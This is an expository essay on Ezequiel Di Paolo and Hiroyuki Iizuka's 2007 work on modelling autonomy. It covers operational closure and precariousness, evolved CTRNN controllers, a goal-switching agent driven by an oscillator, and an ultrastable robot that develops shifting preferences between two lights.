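# Ezequiel Di Paolo and Hiroyuki Iizuka on modelling autonomy and behavioural preference

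## What the authors mean by an autonomous system

Ezequiel Di Paolo and Hiroyuki Iizuka work in artificial life, the field that studies living and cognitive systems by building simulations and machines that share some of their properties. In 2007, at the University of Sussex, they wrote two papers about autonomy, in which they considered what it would take for a system to set its own goals and how much of that a simulated robot can capture. Di Paolo earned a doctorate at Sussex in 1999 and was a Reader there from 2000 to 2009, according to the profile *Ezequiel Di Paolo* by Ikerbasque, the Basque research foundation where Di Paolo is now a research professor. Iizuka had studied at the University of Tokyo and held a Japanese postdoctoral fellowship from 2005 to 2008. Iizuka is now an associate professor at Hokkaido University, according to the university's page *Iizuka Hiroyuki*.

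Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007), in *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, describe a simulated robot that keeps, and sometimes changes, a preference between two lights. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, compare that robot with another that gives itself instructions, and define autonomy as the basis for the comparison. *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* came out first as a Sussex preprint, in April 2007, and *Toward Spinozist Robotics* followed in May. *Toward Spinozist Robotics* was the first to appear in a journal, in *Adaptive Behavior* in 2007. *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* appeared in *BioSystems* in 2008, in a special issue on modelling autonomy.

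### Two uses of the word

Roboticists use "autonomous" loosely. It can mean that a robot moves about, has no cable, adapts, or recharges its own battery. *Autonomy*, a 2007 review by Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo from the same Sussex research centre, collects examples. The broadest usage includes a Mars explorer under remote control. The roboticist Rodney Brooks meant that the robot carries its own power and computing, and Rolf Pfeifer that it can function without human intervention, supervision or instruction. A machine can meet most of these criteria even if a programmer wrote its every move in advance. Froese and colleagues call this behavioural autonomy and distinguish it from constitutive autonomy, in which a system produces its own identity. They object that nearly everything satisfies the behavioural definition, while almost nothing artificial satisfies the constitutive one.

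Di Paolo and Iizuka are concerned with constitutive autonomy. They use "strong autonomy" to mean a system's capacity to set its own laws and goals because it produces and sustains its own identity. They take living organisms as the clearest case and say openly that they are assuming such systems exist.

Di Paolo and Iizuka argue that an organism can have its "own" laws without breaking any law of physics. Physical processes can organise themselves into structures which then constrain those same processes, and a "law" in this sense is such a constraint. To a reductionist, who holds that organisms obey only the laws of physics, talk of an organism's own laws seems to be just a convenient way of speaking. Kant held something similar about purpose in organisms, which he thought we cannot do without as an idea but cannot establish by pure reason. Following the philosopher Hans Jonas, Di Paolo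 and Iizuka also reply that we have two reliable experiences, one of a lawful physical world and one of purposeful action in ourselves and others, and that the reductionist discards the second without saying why. This reply is weaker than the argument about constraints because it only moves the burden of proof.

### The definition

For Di Paolo and Iizuka, an autonomous system consists of "several processes that actively generate and sustain an identity under precarious conditions". The components are processes, such as chemical reactions or patterns of neural activity, rather than things. The authors use "identity" to mean operational closure together with what they call self-distinction.

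A network is operationally closed if every process in it depends on at least one other process in the network. Processes may also depend on any number of outside conditions, as a cell depends on sugar, so a closed network need not be self-sufficient. A finite closed network must contain a loop, because tracing back from any process to one that enables it, and repeating this, eventually leads to a process already visited.

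Self-distinction has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading means only that the relations of dependence determine which processes belong to the system, so no observer has to decide. The strong reading adds that each member helps to affirm the system's identity by its own operation. I think the definition needs the strong reading. Suppose A and B enable each other, and B also enables C, which enables nothing. C meets the literal condition for closure because it depends on another process in the network, but the loop between A and B would run just as well without it.

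The processes in a network are precarious if, without the network's organisation, they would run down even in the same physical surroundings. When a cell's metabolism stops, for example, protein synthesis and membrane repair stop too, even if the temperature and nutrients outside have not changed. A clock's cog is not precarious in this sense, because it stays intact when removed from the clock. This definition of autonomy derives from one that the biologist Francisco Varela gave in 1979, which required a network of mutually dependent processes that forms a recognisable unity but did not include precariousness.

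In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) later split the idea into systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, a distinction the 2007 definition does not make. Their simple example is the glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid of the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells switch on and off by fixed rules. They argue that each type of fragility depends on which aspects of a system are built into its definition and which are emergent, and so can fall apart without upkeep.

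### A chemical cycle, a flame and a cell

Di Paolo and Iizuka illustrate closure with an autocatalytic cycle, a set of reactions whose products speed up one another's production. For example, molecule A promotes the production of B from raw materials, B promotes the production of C, and C promotes the production of A. Each reaction therefore has another reaction in the set among its enabling conditions. If the molecules also decay, stopping the production of A slows the production of B, then of C, and the whole cycle dwindles. If it is kept supplied, the cycle regenerates itself. A reaction either belongs to the cycle or does not, which gives the cycle an identity, at least at a formal level of description. The cycle has a law of its own in the modest sense that this identity fixes how it interacts with its surroundings, and past interactions may in turn alter how it goes on producing itself.

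A living cell's processes also build material parts, which form a physically distinct body. For Di Paolo and Iizuka, this gives a firm basis for talking about behaviour and agency, because the cell is a self-built unity that can behave. They concede that the definition of autonomy may have to change to include what physical self-construction adds, and that precariousness accounts for only part of this.

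Taken literally, Di Paolo and Iizuka's definition seems to count a candle flame as autonomous. The flame's heat vaporises wax, the vapour burns, and the burning gives off heat; if one step is interrupted, the others stop. In *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, published in the same special issue, Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008) exclude flames, whirlpools and tornadoes. A flame recovers from a small puff of air, but it only reacts and never selects an action, whereas a cell uses energy to pump ions across its membrane and so avoids an osmotic crisis. Moreno and colleagues therefore argue that an autonomous system needs interactive processes, which control its exchanges with the environment, as well as the constitutive processes that produce it. Di Paolo and Iizuka also say that cognitive agents actively regulate their exchanges with the environment, but they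 don't include this in their definition.

### Can anyone design such a system?

Di Paolo and Iizuka argue that if a designer fully specifies a system's identity, and nothing the system does can regenerate its own constitution, it can follow only the laws contained in its design, however adaptive or lifelike its performance. Even if the designer has given it ways of changing with experience, at some level it will meet an external limit on how it can change, which they compare to a railway track already laid. A system avoids this only if its limitations result partly from its own dynamics.

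Their qualification that the imposed limit is functional "as opposed to physical" is important, because organisms have physical limits too and are not considered less autonomous for it. The difference must be that the designed system cannot change some rule, such as the one that governs its learning. So learning alone does not make a machine strongly autonomous. The word "partly" is a weakness, because the authors do not say how much of its own limitation a system must produce.

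Di Paolo and Iizuka argue that artificial autonomy need not be a contradiction, even if design rules out autonomy. Instead of specifying the system, the designer looks for a material and an organisation in which an autonomous identity can form itself. Chemists trying to make minimal cells in the laboratory already work somewhat in this spirit. Froese and colleagues trace this research to the early 1990s.

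Di Paolo and Iizuka define autonomy so that a living cell's metabolism is only one way of achieving it, and they see no objection in principle to autonomy at other levels, up to social interaction. In animals, metabolism makes these higher forms possible without fully determining them. A roboticist might therefore model the formation of an identity in behaviour without first building an artificial organism.

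### Coping and openness

The definition concerns how a system is organised, and Di Paolo and Iizuka connect it with behaviour by considering an ordinary day. Psychologists and roboticists mostly study single performances, such as recognising a pattern or reaching a target. While someone hammers in a nail, perception and movement are tightly coupled, and few distractions get through. The authors call this coping. Sometimes coping breaks down, and the person has to adapt before carrying on. The authors say that most robotics deals with coping, and a smaller part with recovery from breakdown.

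But a task ends when the agent succeeds, gives up, or finds the goal out of reach, and in each case the activity brings itself to an end. When it does not, the behaviour starts to look compulsive, like that of a moth at a candle. Another goal need not come next. Their example is someone who puts down a page, looks aimlessly around the desk and hears a car horn. The sound makes the person look towards the window and see that the garden outside needs work. The horn would have been noise during the reading, but now it helps the person form an intention.

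They call this state openness. Coping ends when the agent reaches or loses its goal, whereas openness ends because almost anything can tip the agent into a new activity. In terms of dynamical systems, the mathematics of how states change over time, they suggest that coping is stable and low-dimensional (few variables suffice to describe it) and that openness is typically unstable and high-dimensional. They offer this as a hypothesis, in a section they call a fable, and support it with everyday experience. Modellers can still draw a test from it by checking whether the same small change in the surroundings redirects an agent at one time but not at another. The experiments with the light-seeking robot apply this test to separate committed from open modes.

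### Models and how to evolve them

Di Paolo and Iizuka present their two robots as models of autonomy, not as systems that are autonomous in the strong sense. An instantiation, as they use the term, is a member of the class under study, while a model need not be. A brass orrery, for example, models the solar system although gravity doesn't hold its planets in orbit. A model can leave out most of a phenomenon and still expose a mistaken assumption or prove that an idea is coherent, and the way it fails can also be instructive. The robots therefore have to be judged by what they clarify about autonomy.

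Both models rely on evolutionary robotics, in which repeated selection and mutation replace much of the design by hand. For the light-seeking robot, Iizuka and Di Paolo encoded each controller as a list of numbers and tested a population of 60. The best six passed unchanged into the next generation. Half of the remaining places went to offspring that combined two parents and half to mutated copies, with higher-ranked controllers favoured as parents. The experimenter writes the fitness function, which scores the controllers for selection, but does not have to specify how a robot should achieve a high score.

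Di Paolo and Iizuka use an experiment by Tuci, Quinn and Harvey to argue that waiting long enough does not ensure that a strongly autonomous robot will emerge. A robot had to find a goal it could not see from a distance, using a light that stood next to the goal in half the cases and far from it in the other half. A good robot would find out on an early trial which case it was in, and remember. When the score counted only arrivals at the goal, no learning evolved. The robots settled on a fixed habit, such as always going left, and succeeded half the time, because averaged over all trials the light gave no information about where the goal was. Having less control over the solution, Tuci and colleagues had to think more about the conditions in which it evolved. They gave extra reward for approaching the light in the early generations and later withdrew it. This time, robots that could learn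 evolved.

Experimenters also randomise starting positions and internal states so that only robust controllers survive, which selects against the instability that openness seems to need. Evolved robots tend to hover around their targets, like the moth.

The controller in both models is a continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN, a small network in which neurons can feed back on one another. Each neuron $i$ follows the equation

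$$\tau_i \frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ji}\, z_j + I_i, \qquad z_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(y_j+b_j)}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the neuron's internal state, comparable to a cell's electrical potential, and $t$ is time. The time constant $\tau_i$ sets how slowly the state changes. $N$ is the number of neurons, $w_{ji}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, and $I_i$ is external input, such as a sensor reading. The firing rate $z_j$ lies between 0 and 1, and the bias $b_j$ shifts the state at which neuron $j$ fires at half its maximum. Without any input, the term $-y_i$ makes the state decay to zero.

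Feedback lets such a network remember without any change in its connections. For example, a neuron could excite itself with strength 8 and have a bias of −3, both within the ranges Iizuka and Di Paolo allowed. With no outside input, it can rest at a state of about 0.8, where it hardly fires, or at about 7.9, where it fires almost at full rate. If a brief input pushes it from the low state past about 1.7, it moves to the high state and stays there after the input ends. The landmark robots of Tuci and colleagues also had fixed connections, so they held whatever they learned in states of this general kind. The robot that prefers one light to another also has plasticity, meaning that its connection strengths $w_{ji}$ can change during its lifetime.

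## The robot that gives itself instructions

With artificial evolution, an experimenter can reward a robot for keeping its battery charged and leave the method open, instead of programming it to go to a green light when the battery runs low. Di Paolo and Iizuka think it too optimistic to hope that this will eventually produce a strongly autonomous robot, even though such a robot would presumably do well on any sufficiently broad goal. Natural evolution works on organisms that are already autonomous. Artificial evolution selects robots by their average scores, and it easily gets stuck on a mediocre solution when the ingredients of a better one bring no advantage by themselves.

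### What the designers had to add

The landmark robots that always went left got stuck in this way. The temporary reward for approaching the light led robots to go there first, where they could find out whether the goal was close by. Selection could then favour robots that remembered the answer, which had been no use before.

In 1994, Brian Yamauchi and Randall Beer tried to evolve an undivided network for a one-dimensional version of the task and failed, as Tuci, Harvey and Quinn (2002) recount in *Evolving integrated controllers for autonomous learning robots using dynamic neural networks*. Yamauchi and Beer then evolved separate modules, which they had defined themselves, and hard-wired a reinforcement signal. In *An evolutionary ecological approach to the study of learning behaviour*, Tuci, Quinn and Harvey (2003) needed neither predefined modules nor a hard-wired signal, and intervened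 more in the scoring than Yamauchi and Beer had, but less in the network's design.

Blynel, in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning-Like Abilities for Robots*, objects that their scoring was very complex and specific to the task. But Blynel's own robots ran into the same trouble with a simpler score. Each robot moved along a line with a reward zone at one end or the other. Let $f_1$ be the time it spent in the zone when the zone was on the left, and $f_2$ the time when it was on the right. Without a penalty for favouring one end, the robots collected their reward at one end only. The score that worked was proportional to

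$$f_1 + f_2 - |f_1 - f_2| = 2\min(f_1, f_2),$$

which is zero for a robot that only ever finds the zone on one side.

In *Evolutionary Robotics* (2005), Harvey, Di Paolo and colleagues recommended the method for building models of cognition with "minimal (or controllable) prejudices". These experiments fit "controllable" better than "minimal". Di Paolo and Iizuka describe an apparent paradox: the system should in some sense build itself, yet more sophisticated behaviour may require more thought from the designer.

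Selection for robustness also leaves robots hovering around their targets, which Di Paolo and Iizuka suspect is a sign of bad design. They suggest choosing components, or forms of interaction with the surroundings, that will sometimes destabilise the controller. A more direct remedy would be to add a part that switches the goal, and they built an agent with such a part to show what is wrong with this approach.

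### From an external signal to an internal one

The agent comes from a task that Beer published in 2003. A simulated agent moves left and right while an object falls towards it, and has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It senses the object through a fan of rays, which feed a CTRNN whose output sets the agent's velocity. According to the philosopher Andy Clark in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Beer studied such "minimally cognitive" behaviour because it looks suited to the traditional method of breaking a problem into parts, and he wanted to show that a dynamical explanation could begin to account for it. Beer's agents told the objects apart by their absolute size. When Di Paolo and Inman Harvey varied the sizes, they evolved agents that used shape instead.

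Di Paolo and Iizuka added an external signal to the network. The agent should catch circles and avoid diamonds when the experimenter sets the signal to 0, and do the reverse when it is 1. They also made the sensors binary, so that a ray registers only whether something crosses it. This makes the input more ambiguous and encourages the agent to move about to tell the shapes apart. An extra neuron controls the focus by widening or narrowing the fan of rays. Di Paolo and Iizuka compared ten evolutionary runs with and without this neuron and found that focus control was important for evolving agents that could change their behaviour on instruction. The best agents succeeded more than 85% of the time with either goal, over a fairly large range of object sizes and with noisy sensors.

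So far a person chooses the goal. To replace that person, Di Paolo and Iizuka connected the network to a small oscillator, which they describe as easy to design by hand. It has two neurons, each connected to itself and to the other, and receives input from the visual sensors. By the CTRNN equation, the state of neuron 1 stops changing wherever

$$y_1 = w_{11} z_1 + w_{21} z_2 + I_1.$$

This condition describes a curve in the plane of the two neurons' states, called a nullcline, and neuron 2 has its own curve. The pair can come to rest only where the curves cross. When no object is in view, there is no stable crossing, so the pair keeps cycling. An object in view changes the input, which moves the curves and creates two stable crossings. Neuron 1 fires at a low rate at one and a high rate at the other. Which one the pair settles at depends on its phase in the cycle when the input arrived.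 Neuron 1's firing rate then replaces the external signal.

If a circle appears just as the oscillator is about to fall into the low state, the agent catches it. If the same circle appears a little later, the oscillator may go to the high state instead, and the agent then moves away. When Di Paolo and Iizuka dropped circles repeatedly, the agent approached some and avoided others, and it did the same with diamonds. The choice depends on an internal condition, the oscillator's phase, and on external ones such as the position and timing of the falling object. They remark that an observer could call the agent "capricious".

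They wanted this mixture because they think either kind of condition alone would rule out autonomy. A robot that only reacts to its surroundings is driven from outside, while one governed only by its internal dynamics is blind to its situation and has nothing to determine itself against. They add that if blind persistence were the model of autonomy, we should think of mountains as alive. They also hold that a system controlled by one of its own parts does not determine itself, and the oscillator is such a part, even though it avoids both blindness and mere reaction.

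### The oscillator in another room

The network had already evolved when the oscillator was added, and Di Paolo and Iizuka point out that the oscillator could just as well sit in another room and send its signal by remote control. The two are therefore one system only because the designer counts them as one, which makes them "a system by convention". A module now sets the signal that the experimenter used to set. Di Paolo and Iizuka call this a homuncular solution, after the homunculus, the imaginary little man in the head who does a person's thinking. They say that a more sophisticated version, without clearly separate modules, would be conceptually no different. For them, new goals must therefore come from the way a system is organised, and autonomy "is not a function".

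The trouble with the remote-control step is that it seems to apply to brains as well. Imagine that surgeons could move an animal's hypothalamus, which helps to regulate hunger and thirst, to another room and keep all its connections working. The animal would eat and drink as before, and hardly anyone would conclude that its hypothalamus had only ever belonged to it by convention. (A radio link would not be enough for this, since the hypothalamus also exchanges blood and hormones with the body. That helps Di Paolo and Iizuka a little, because the oscillator exchanges nothing but signals.)

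Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, illustrate the same point with a thermostat whose temperature sensor is in one house and whose radiator is in another. The sensor affects the radiator, but the radiator's heat never reaches the sensor. If both are in the same house, the heat returns to the sensor through the air and closes the loop of influence, although the components are the same. Lengthening the wire between them, even by a mile, would not break this loop, because it depends on which components affect which, and little on distance.

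A better test is to remove a part and see what happens to the rest. The oscillator keeps oscillating without the network, and the network still catches circles or diamonds according to whatever signal it receives, even if the oscillator is gone. Neither needs the other to keep working, whereas an animal would soon die without its hypothalamus. The agent therefore lacks the closure and precariousness that Di Paolo and Iizuka require of an autonomous system. They are right that this agent is not autonomous, but their definition gives a better reason than the remote control argument does.

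### Would a distributed version be any different?

Di Paolo and Iizuka give no experiment and hardly any argument for the step from modules to distributed networks. One of Blynel's experiments offers some evidence for it, though Blynel had a different purpose. A simulated robot had to explore a T-shaped maze, find the arm with the reward, and go straight there on later trials. Its network had four hidden neurons and two motor neurons, all connected to one another, and nobody divided it into modules. In six of ten evolutionary runs, the best robots reached the maximum score.

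Blynel examined one successful network and found that a single hidden neuron ended the first trial in a very different state depending on where the reward had been. When Blynel set that neuron's starting state by hand, at 51 values from −2.5 to 2.5, the robot turned left whenever the value was below −0.3 and right whenever it was above −0.1. The evolved neuron was a switch that an experimenter could operate, much like the external signal in the circle-catching agent.

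This partly supports Di Paolo and Iizuka by showing that an undivided network can still contain something like a controller. But this neuron receives connections from all the others, and during a normal run its state reflects what the robot has encountered in the maze. It too could work from another room, but it is hardly an add-on. (The comparison concerns only control, since the robot does not set its own goals either; the reward is always the goal.) The presence of a controlling part and the arbitrariness of the system's boundary are therefore separate objections, though both can be raised against the oscillator.

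The setting of goals might also be spread so thoroughly through a network that removing any part would make the rest run down. Such a network would have the mutual dependence that the oscillator lacks, and it sounds like what Di Paolo and Iizuka are asking for. They need some way to tell it from a merely distributed version of the homunculus, and the remote-control argument does not provide one.

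### Function as performance and function as role

A functionalist, who identifies a mental capacity by its causal role, could explain the agent's failure differently. Its choices seem capricious because the oscillator's phase is unrelated to anything the agent needs. If some objects recharged its battery, and the signal depended on the charge and on which objects had helped before, the choices would look much less arbitrary. On this view, the failure shows only that the agent is a bad example of a goal-setting function.

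Di Paolo and Iizuka could reply that the designer has still decided that the battery matters. They object to where the goals come from, so better behaviour would not remove the objection. They say that autonomy concerns what a system is, that this has clear consequences for what it does, and that a model which starts from the consequences risks trivialising autonomy. They present the agent as a "computer-enhanced thought experiment", and one unsatisfactory agent could not prove that every functional model must fail. The general claim rests on their definition, and they give someone who defines autonomy as flexible goal selection no independent reason to accept it.

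Di Paolo and Iizuka use "function" to mean something a system does, such as choosing a goal. But philosophers also call a property functional if it consists in a pattern of causal roles that different materials could realise. Operational closure, by which they define autonomy, seems to be such a property, because a process belongs to the network through how it depends on other processes, whatever they are made of. Autonomy could then be functional in this second sense even if it isn't something a system does, and nothing so far prevents a computer from having it.

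Villalobos and Dewhurst argue that a computer could be autonomous. They direct their argument at enactivism, the approach to cognition that developed from Varela's work, and they count Di Paolo as one of its main representatives. They take a physical Turing machine, a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules, and treat the tape as its environment. The machine's actions depend on what it reads, and what it reads next depends on what it has written and where it has moved. The machine and its tape therefore form the same kind of loop as the thermostat in one house.

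The self-instructing agent also has such a loop. Its movements and its focus change what the rays register, and the rays feed both the network and the oscillator. This loop of influence is not enough for closure, because Di Paolo and Iizuka's definition concerns the conditions that make a process possible. A radiator, for example, can affect a sensor without keeping it working.

Enactivists also require self-determination. For this, Villalobos and Dewhurst rely on the biologist Humberto Maturana, who held that outside events only trigger changes in a system, while its structure determines what those changes are. A Turing machine meets this standard because the same symbol leads to different actions in differently built machines. But Maturana applied the idea to all physical systems, including tape recorders. Even the circle-catching agent with a person at the switch would then be self-determining,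 so the criterion cannot draw the distinction that Di Paolo and Iizuka want.

Precariousness is a harder condition for a computer to satisfy. Villalobos and Dewhurst imagine a mobile Turing machine that runs on chemical energy and uses its computations to find more of it, so its computations and its energy supply depend on each other. They claim only that this would be precariousness to some degree, "or something close to that", and that it shows a conceptual possibility.

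In a reply, *Maintaining coherence in the situated cognition debate*, Casper and Artese (2020) object that Villalobos and Dewhurst have relied on Maturana's older theory. Enactivists now hold that closure is not sufficient for autonomy and that a system must also be adaptive, meaning that it regulates its states and its relation to its surroundings to stay within the limits of its viability. A Turing machine with its tape does not do this. The objection works well against the ordinary Turing machine, but Casper and Artese do not discuss the foraging one, which might well regulate itself in this way if it looked for energy before running out. They also argue that, for enactivists, the biological body contributes something to cognition that no description independent of its material can capture. That would exclude computers, but it is hard to reconcile with a definition that Di Paolo and Iizuka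 worded to avoid requiring metabolism.

The foraging machine seems to satisfy closure and precariousness as the 2007 definition states them, at least for its two processes of computing and collecting energy. Di Paolo and Iizuka could still exclude it because its designer supplied the rule table and the hardware, and it rebuilds neither. That objection concerns self-production, so it would not apply to a computer that maintained its own parts and whose rules arose from its own activity, even if every step it took were a computation.

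## The robot that prefers one light to another

The circle-catching agent may change its choice from one object to the next. A real preference, such as a liking for spicy food, lasts longer, although it can change. Di Paolo and Iizuka use the light-seeking robot to model this kind of preference.

### What counts as a preference

The idea of preference comes from the neurologist Kurt Goldstein, who in 1934 described preferred behaviour as a small subset of what an organism could do, marked by a feeling of comfort and correctness. Other behaviour feels difficult and clumsy. An animal does what it prefers more often, but on this view the frequency results from the preference and does not define it. Iizuka and Di Paolo define a preference as the strength of an agent's commitment to a choice. An experimenter can measure this by disturbing the agent and seeing whether it keeps to its choice. A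 preference must also last for some time without being permanent.

Goldstein held that preferences originate partly inside the organism and partly outside it. Someone who always sits in the same position, for example, gradually makes that position comfortable, and so has more reason to sit that way again. Iizuka and Di Paolo conclude that a module labelled "Motivation" cannot capture a preference. In their view, a preference constrains behaviour and is shaped by it in turn, and is not contained in any single part of the agent.

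Iizuka and Di Paolo also reject a simple model based on attractors, which are states or patterns that a system returns to after small disturbances. Suppose a robot's network had two fixed attractors, one for each behaviour. Without noise, the robot would repeat the same behaviour forever. Noise could push the network into the other attractor, but that change would be random and have little to do with preference. They want the robot's history to change the attractors themselves.

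These alternatives don't cover every case, because ordinary sensory input can also move a network from one attractor to another. Ito and colleagues built a humanoid robot that switched between two ways of handling a ball when a person moved the ball. Iizuka and Di Paolo object that this shows only switching triggered from outside, whereas they also wanted to study more spontaneous changes.

### From Spinoza to Ashby

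The "Spinozist" in their title refers to Spinoza's doctrine of *conatus*, or striving, which holds that each thing strives, as far as it can, to persevere in its being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Psychological Theory* (2001) explains that, for ordinary objects, the doctrine resembles a principle of inertia, in which a thing stays in its present state unless something external changes it. Such a principle is not enough for Spinoza's account of people, who try to change their state in order to know more or live with greater force.

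Spinoza bases the doctrine on the claim that only an external cause can destroy a thing. Time bombs and lit candles are apparent counterexamples. Iizuka and Di Paolo accept the claim for the simplest living systems but doubt that it holds for more complex ones, which can have autoimmune diseases.

Di Paolo and Iizuka interpret striving as resolving, through action, a tension that begins inside the agent, as when a hungry animal looks for food. They define tension as a state that leads to changes in the system's organisation, and satisfaction as a state in which the organisation stays the same. In the robot, the connection strengths are the organisation that can change.

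This follows the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's idea of ultrastability. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) imagined an automatic pilot connected the wrong way round to an aeroplane's ailerons, the flaps that control roll. An ordinary automatic pilot would respond to a small roll by making it larger, and would keep doing so to the end. An ultrastable one would do the same only until the roll was large enough to trigger changes in its own settings. These changes would continue until one happened to level the plane.

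Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, calls this arrangement double feedback. One loop runs from action to perception and back. The other runs through what Ashby called essential variables, such as body temperature or blood sugar, which an organism must keep within limits to survive. When these variables leave their limits, they change the parameters that govern behaviour. Di Paolo also asks how an essential variable can leave its limits without killing the organism, and in what sense it is essential if it can. The same question applies to the light-seeking robot, whose essential variables are the firing rates of its neurons. If those rates stay out of range, the only direct consequence is that the robot's connections keep changing.

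Translating Spinoza's idea into ultrastability also changes what perseveres. Iizuka and Di Paolo identify a system's organisation with its essence or being in Spinoza's sense. But an ultrastable system under tension gives up its current organisation and need not return to it. It strives only to be settled in some organisation. That suits a model of changing preferences, but it differs from Spinoza's claim that a thing strives to keep its own being.

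### A robot that recovers from swapped vision

Di Paolo had already applied ultrastability to phototaxis, or movement towards a light. In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), he evolved robots to approach a series of lights while keeping their neurons within a homeostatic region, a range of firing rates within which a neuron's incoming connections do not change.

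Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sides of the robots' vision, which had never happened during their evolution. At first they could no longer find the lights. In most cases this drove neurons out of their homeostatic regions, so the connections began to change. After a long period of failure, the robots approached lights again. They also recovered from drastic changes in the strength of their sensors and motors.

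The rule for changing connections responds to firing rates, not to lights. The behaviour therefore recovers along with the firing rates only if evolution has linked the two, so that a robot that keeps missing the light cannot easily keep its neurons' firing rates in range. Di Paolo and Iizuka report that some of the evolved robots had this link.

### Two regions for two lights

Iizuka and Di Paolo modelled preference by giving neurons two homeostatic regions and tying each region to a different light. The robot is a disc with two motors and a pair of sensors for each kind of light, A and B. Its controller is a CTRNN with ten neurons, all connected to one another. Four neurons receive sensor input, two drive the motors, and the other four are internal.

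Each internal neuron has a low region, with firing rates from 0.15 to 0.4, and a high region, from 0.6 to 0.85. In two of these neurons the low region belongs to light A and the high region to light B, and in the other two the regions are reversed. The input and motor neurons have a single region each, because two regions would have biased the robot's senses and prescribed its style of movement. Di Paolo and Iizuka say the network is in box A when all the neurons fire in the regions for A, and box B is the equivalent for light B.

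Outside the regions, the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ changes according to

$$\Delta w_{ji} = \eta_{ji}\, z_j\, p(z_i).$$

Here $\Delta w_{ji}$ is the change per unit of time. The learning rate $\eta_{ji}$ lies between 0 and 0.9, and evolution sets it separately for each connection. The sending neuron's firing rate is $z_j$, and $p(z_i)$ is a plasticity value that depends on the receiving neuron's firing rate. For an internal neuron, $p$ is zero in both regions. It is positive when the firing rate is below 0.15 or between 0.5 and 0.6, and negative when the rate is between 0.4 and 0.5 or above 0.85.

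Suppose the receiver fires at 0.45, the sender fires at 0.8 and the learning rate is 0.3. The authors give the plasticity function only as a graph, so let the plasticity value be −0.5 for illustration. The change is then

$$0.3 \times 0.8 \times (-0.5) = -0.12$$

per unit of time. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1, so a connection of strength 2 falls to 1.988 in one step. The receiver now gets slightly less excitation, which tends to lower its firing rate towards 0.4, the edge of the low region. If it had been firing at 0.55, the connection would have grown stronger and pushed the rate up towards 0.6. The rule therefore pushes a neuron towards the nearer region, whereas Ashby's machine changed its settings blindly until something worked.

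Each of the four internal neurons can settle in either region, so there are $2^4 = 16$ combinations in which the connections to all of them stop changing. Only two of these correspond to box A and box B. Selection had to favour these two over the fourteen mixed combinations and tie each box to approaching a particular light, because the plasticity rule does neither.

### What selection rewarded

Iizuka and Di Paolo evolved the robots on four tasks. In two, a single light appeared, either A or B. In the other two, both lights appeared, 90 degrees apart from the robot's point of view. One was steady and the other was a blinking decoy, and the robot had to approach the steady one. Without the decoy, the robots would never have seen both lights at once during evolution or had to ignore one.

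Each robot went through every task three times, with its connections reset at the start of each run. A run consisted of eight presentations of 700 to 1,000 time steps, and only the last three counted, so as not to penalise slow changes in the connections. The score for a presentation was

$$(F_D + F_p)\,F_H.$$

$F_D$ is the proportion by which the robot reduced its distance to the target, and $F_p$ is the proportion of time it spent within 15 units of the target. $F_H$ measures homeostasis. At each time step, a neuron scores 1 if it fires in the region for the target light, 0 if it fires in the region for the other light, and 0.5 if it fires anywhere else. $F_H$ is the average of these scores over all neurons and the whole presentation.

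For example, a robot that starts 120 units from the light and ends 6 units away has an $F_D$ of 0.95. If it spends 40% of the time close to the light and has an $F_H$ of 0.8, it scores $(0.95 + 0.4) \times 0.8 = 1.08$. A robot that moves the same way but has an $F_H$ of 0.4 scores half as much. Selection therefore favoured robots that approached each light with their neurons in the matching box.

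### A choice without a cue

Robots that could approach both lights evolved easily, but robots that also kept each behaviour in its own box were harder to obtain. Iizuka and Di Paolo studied one successful robot in depth, and all their results come from it. They wanted to show that their view of preference was coherent and to generate hypotheses, and they left statistics over many evolved robots to later work.

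Even this robot did not always keep its neurons in the right regions. It could do so while approaching A more than 100 times in a row, but it was less stable with B. While it approached B, one or two of its four internal neurons sometimes stayed in the region for A. Di Paolo and Iizuka do not consider this a major problem, because the other neurons still differed between the two behaviours. But up to half of the internal neurons were then in the wrong region, in the kind of mixed combination that the plasticity rule allows.

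To look for a preference, Di Paolo and Iizuka presented the robot with 100 pairs of steady lights, so that it had no cue about which to approach. On the first presentation it wandered off while its connections were still settling. After that it went to one light or the other and never stopped between them. It preferred B for roughly the first 25 presentations and A for about the next 35, and it changed preference four times in all. That is more than usual, since the average over 100 runs was 1.16 changes per 100 presentations, counting only preferences that lasted for more than three visits.

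Di Paolo and Iizuka then repeated the run from the same starting point but froze the connections partway through. When they froze them at presentation 20, the robot stayed with B until the end, and when they froze them at presentation 50, it stayed with A. In the original run it had changed preference soon after each of these points, which suggests that the changes depended on plasticity. Two runs are weak evidence, though, because a robot that changes preference about once in 100 presentations will often go 50 without changing. They also note that a CTRNN can in principle switch between behaviours with fixed connections, and conclude only that such switches are not common in the cases they examined.

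### Disturbing the choice

To test the strength of the preference, Iizuka and Di Paolo returned to presentation 50, when the robot preferred A, and swapped the two lights while it was on its way. After an early swap, the robot turned and went to A in its new position. After a later swap, it went to A or B depending on which way it was facing. If the swap came after step 350, the robot was so close to B, now in A's old position, that it stayed there.

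Di Paolo and Iizuka take this last result to show that a strong enough change in the surroundings can change the robot's preference. But they report only where the robot was at step 800 of the same presentation. They define a preference as something that has to last, and the robot might have gone back to A when the next pair of lights appeared.

In further tests, one light also disappeared. When A vanished and B took its place, the robot approached B only if it was already close, even though it had been heading for that spot. When B vanished and A took its place, the robot found A. When A vanished and B stayed where it was, the robot usually ignored B, even though B was as bright as the A it had found in the previous test, and in the same position.

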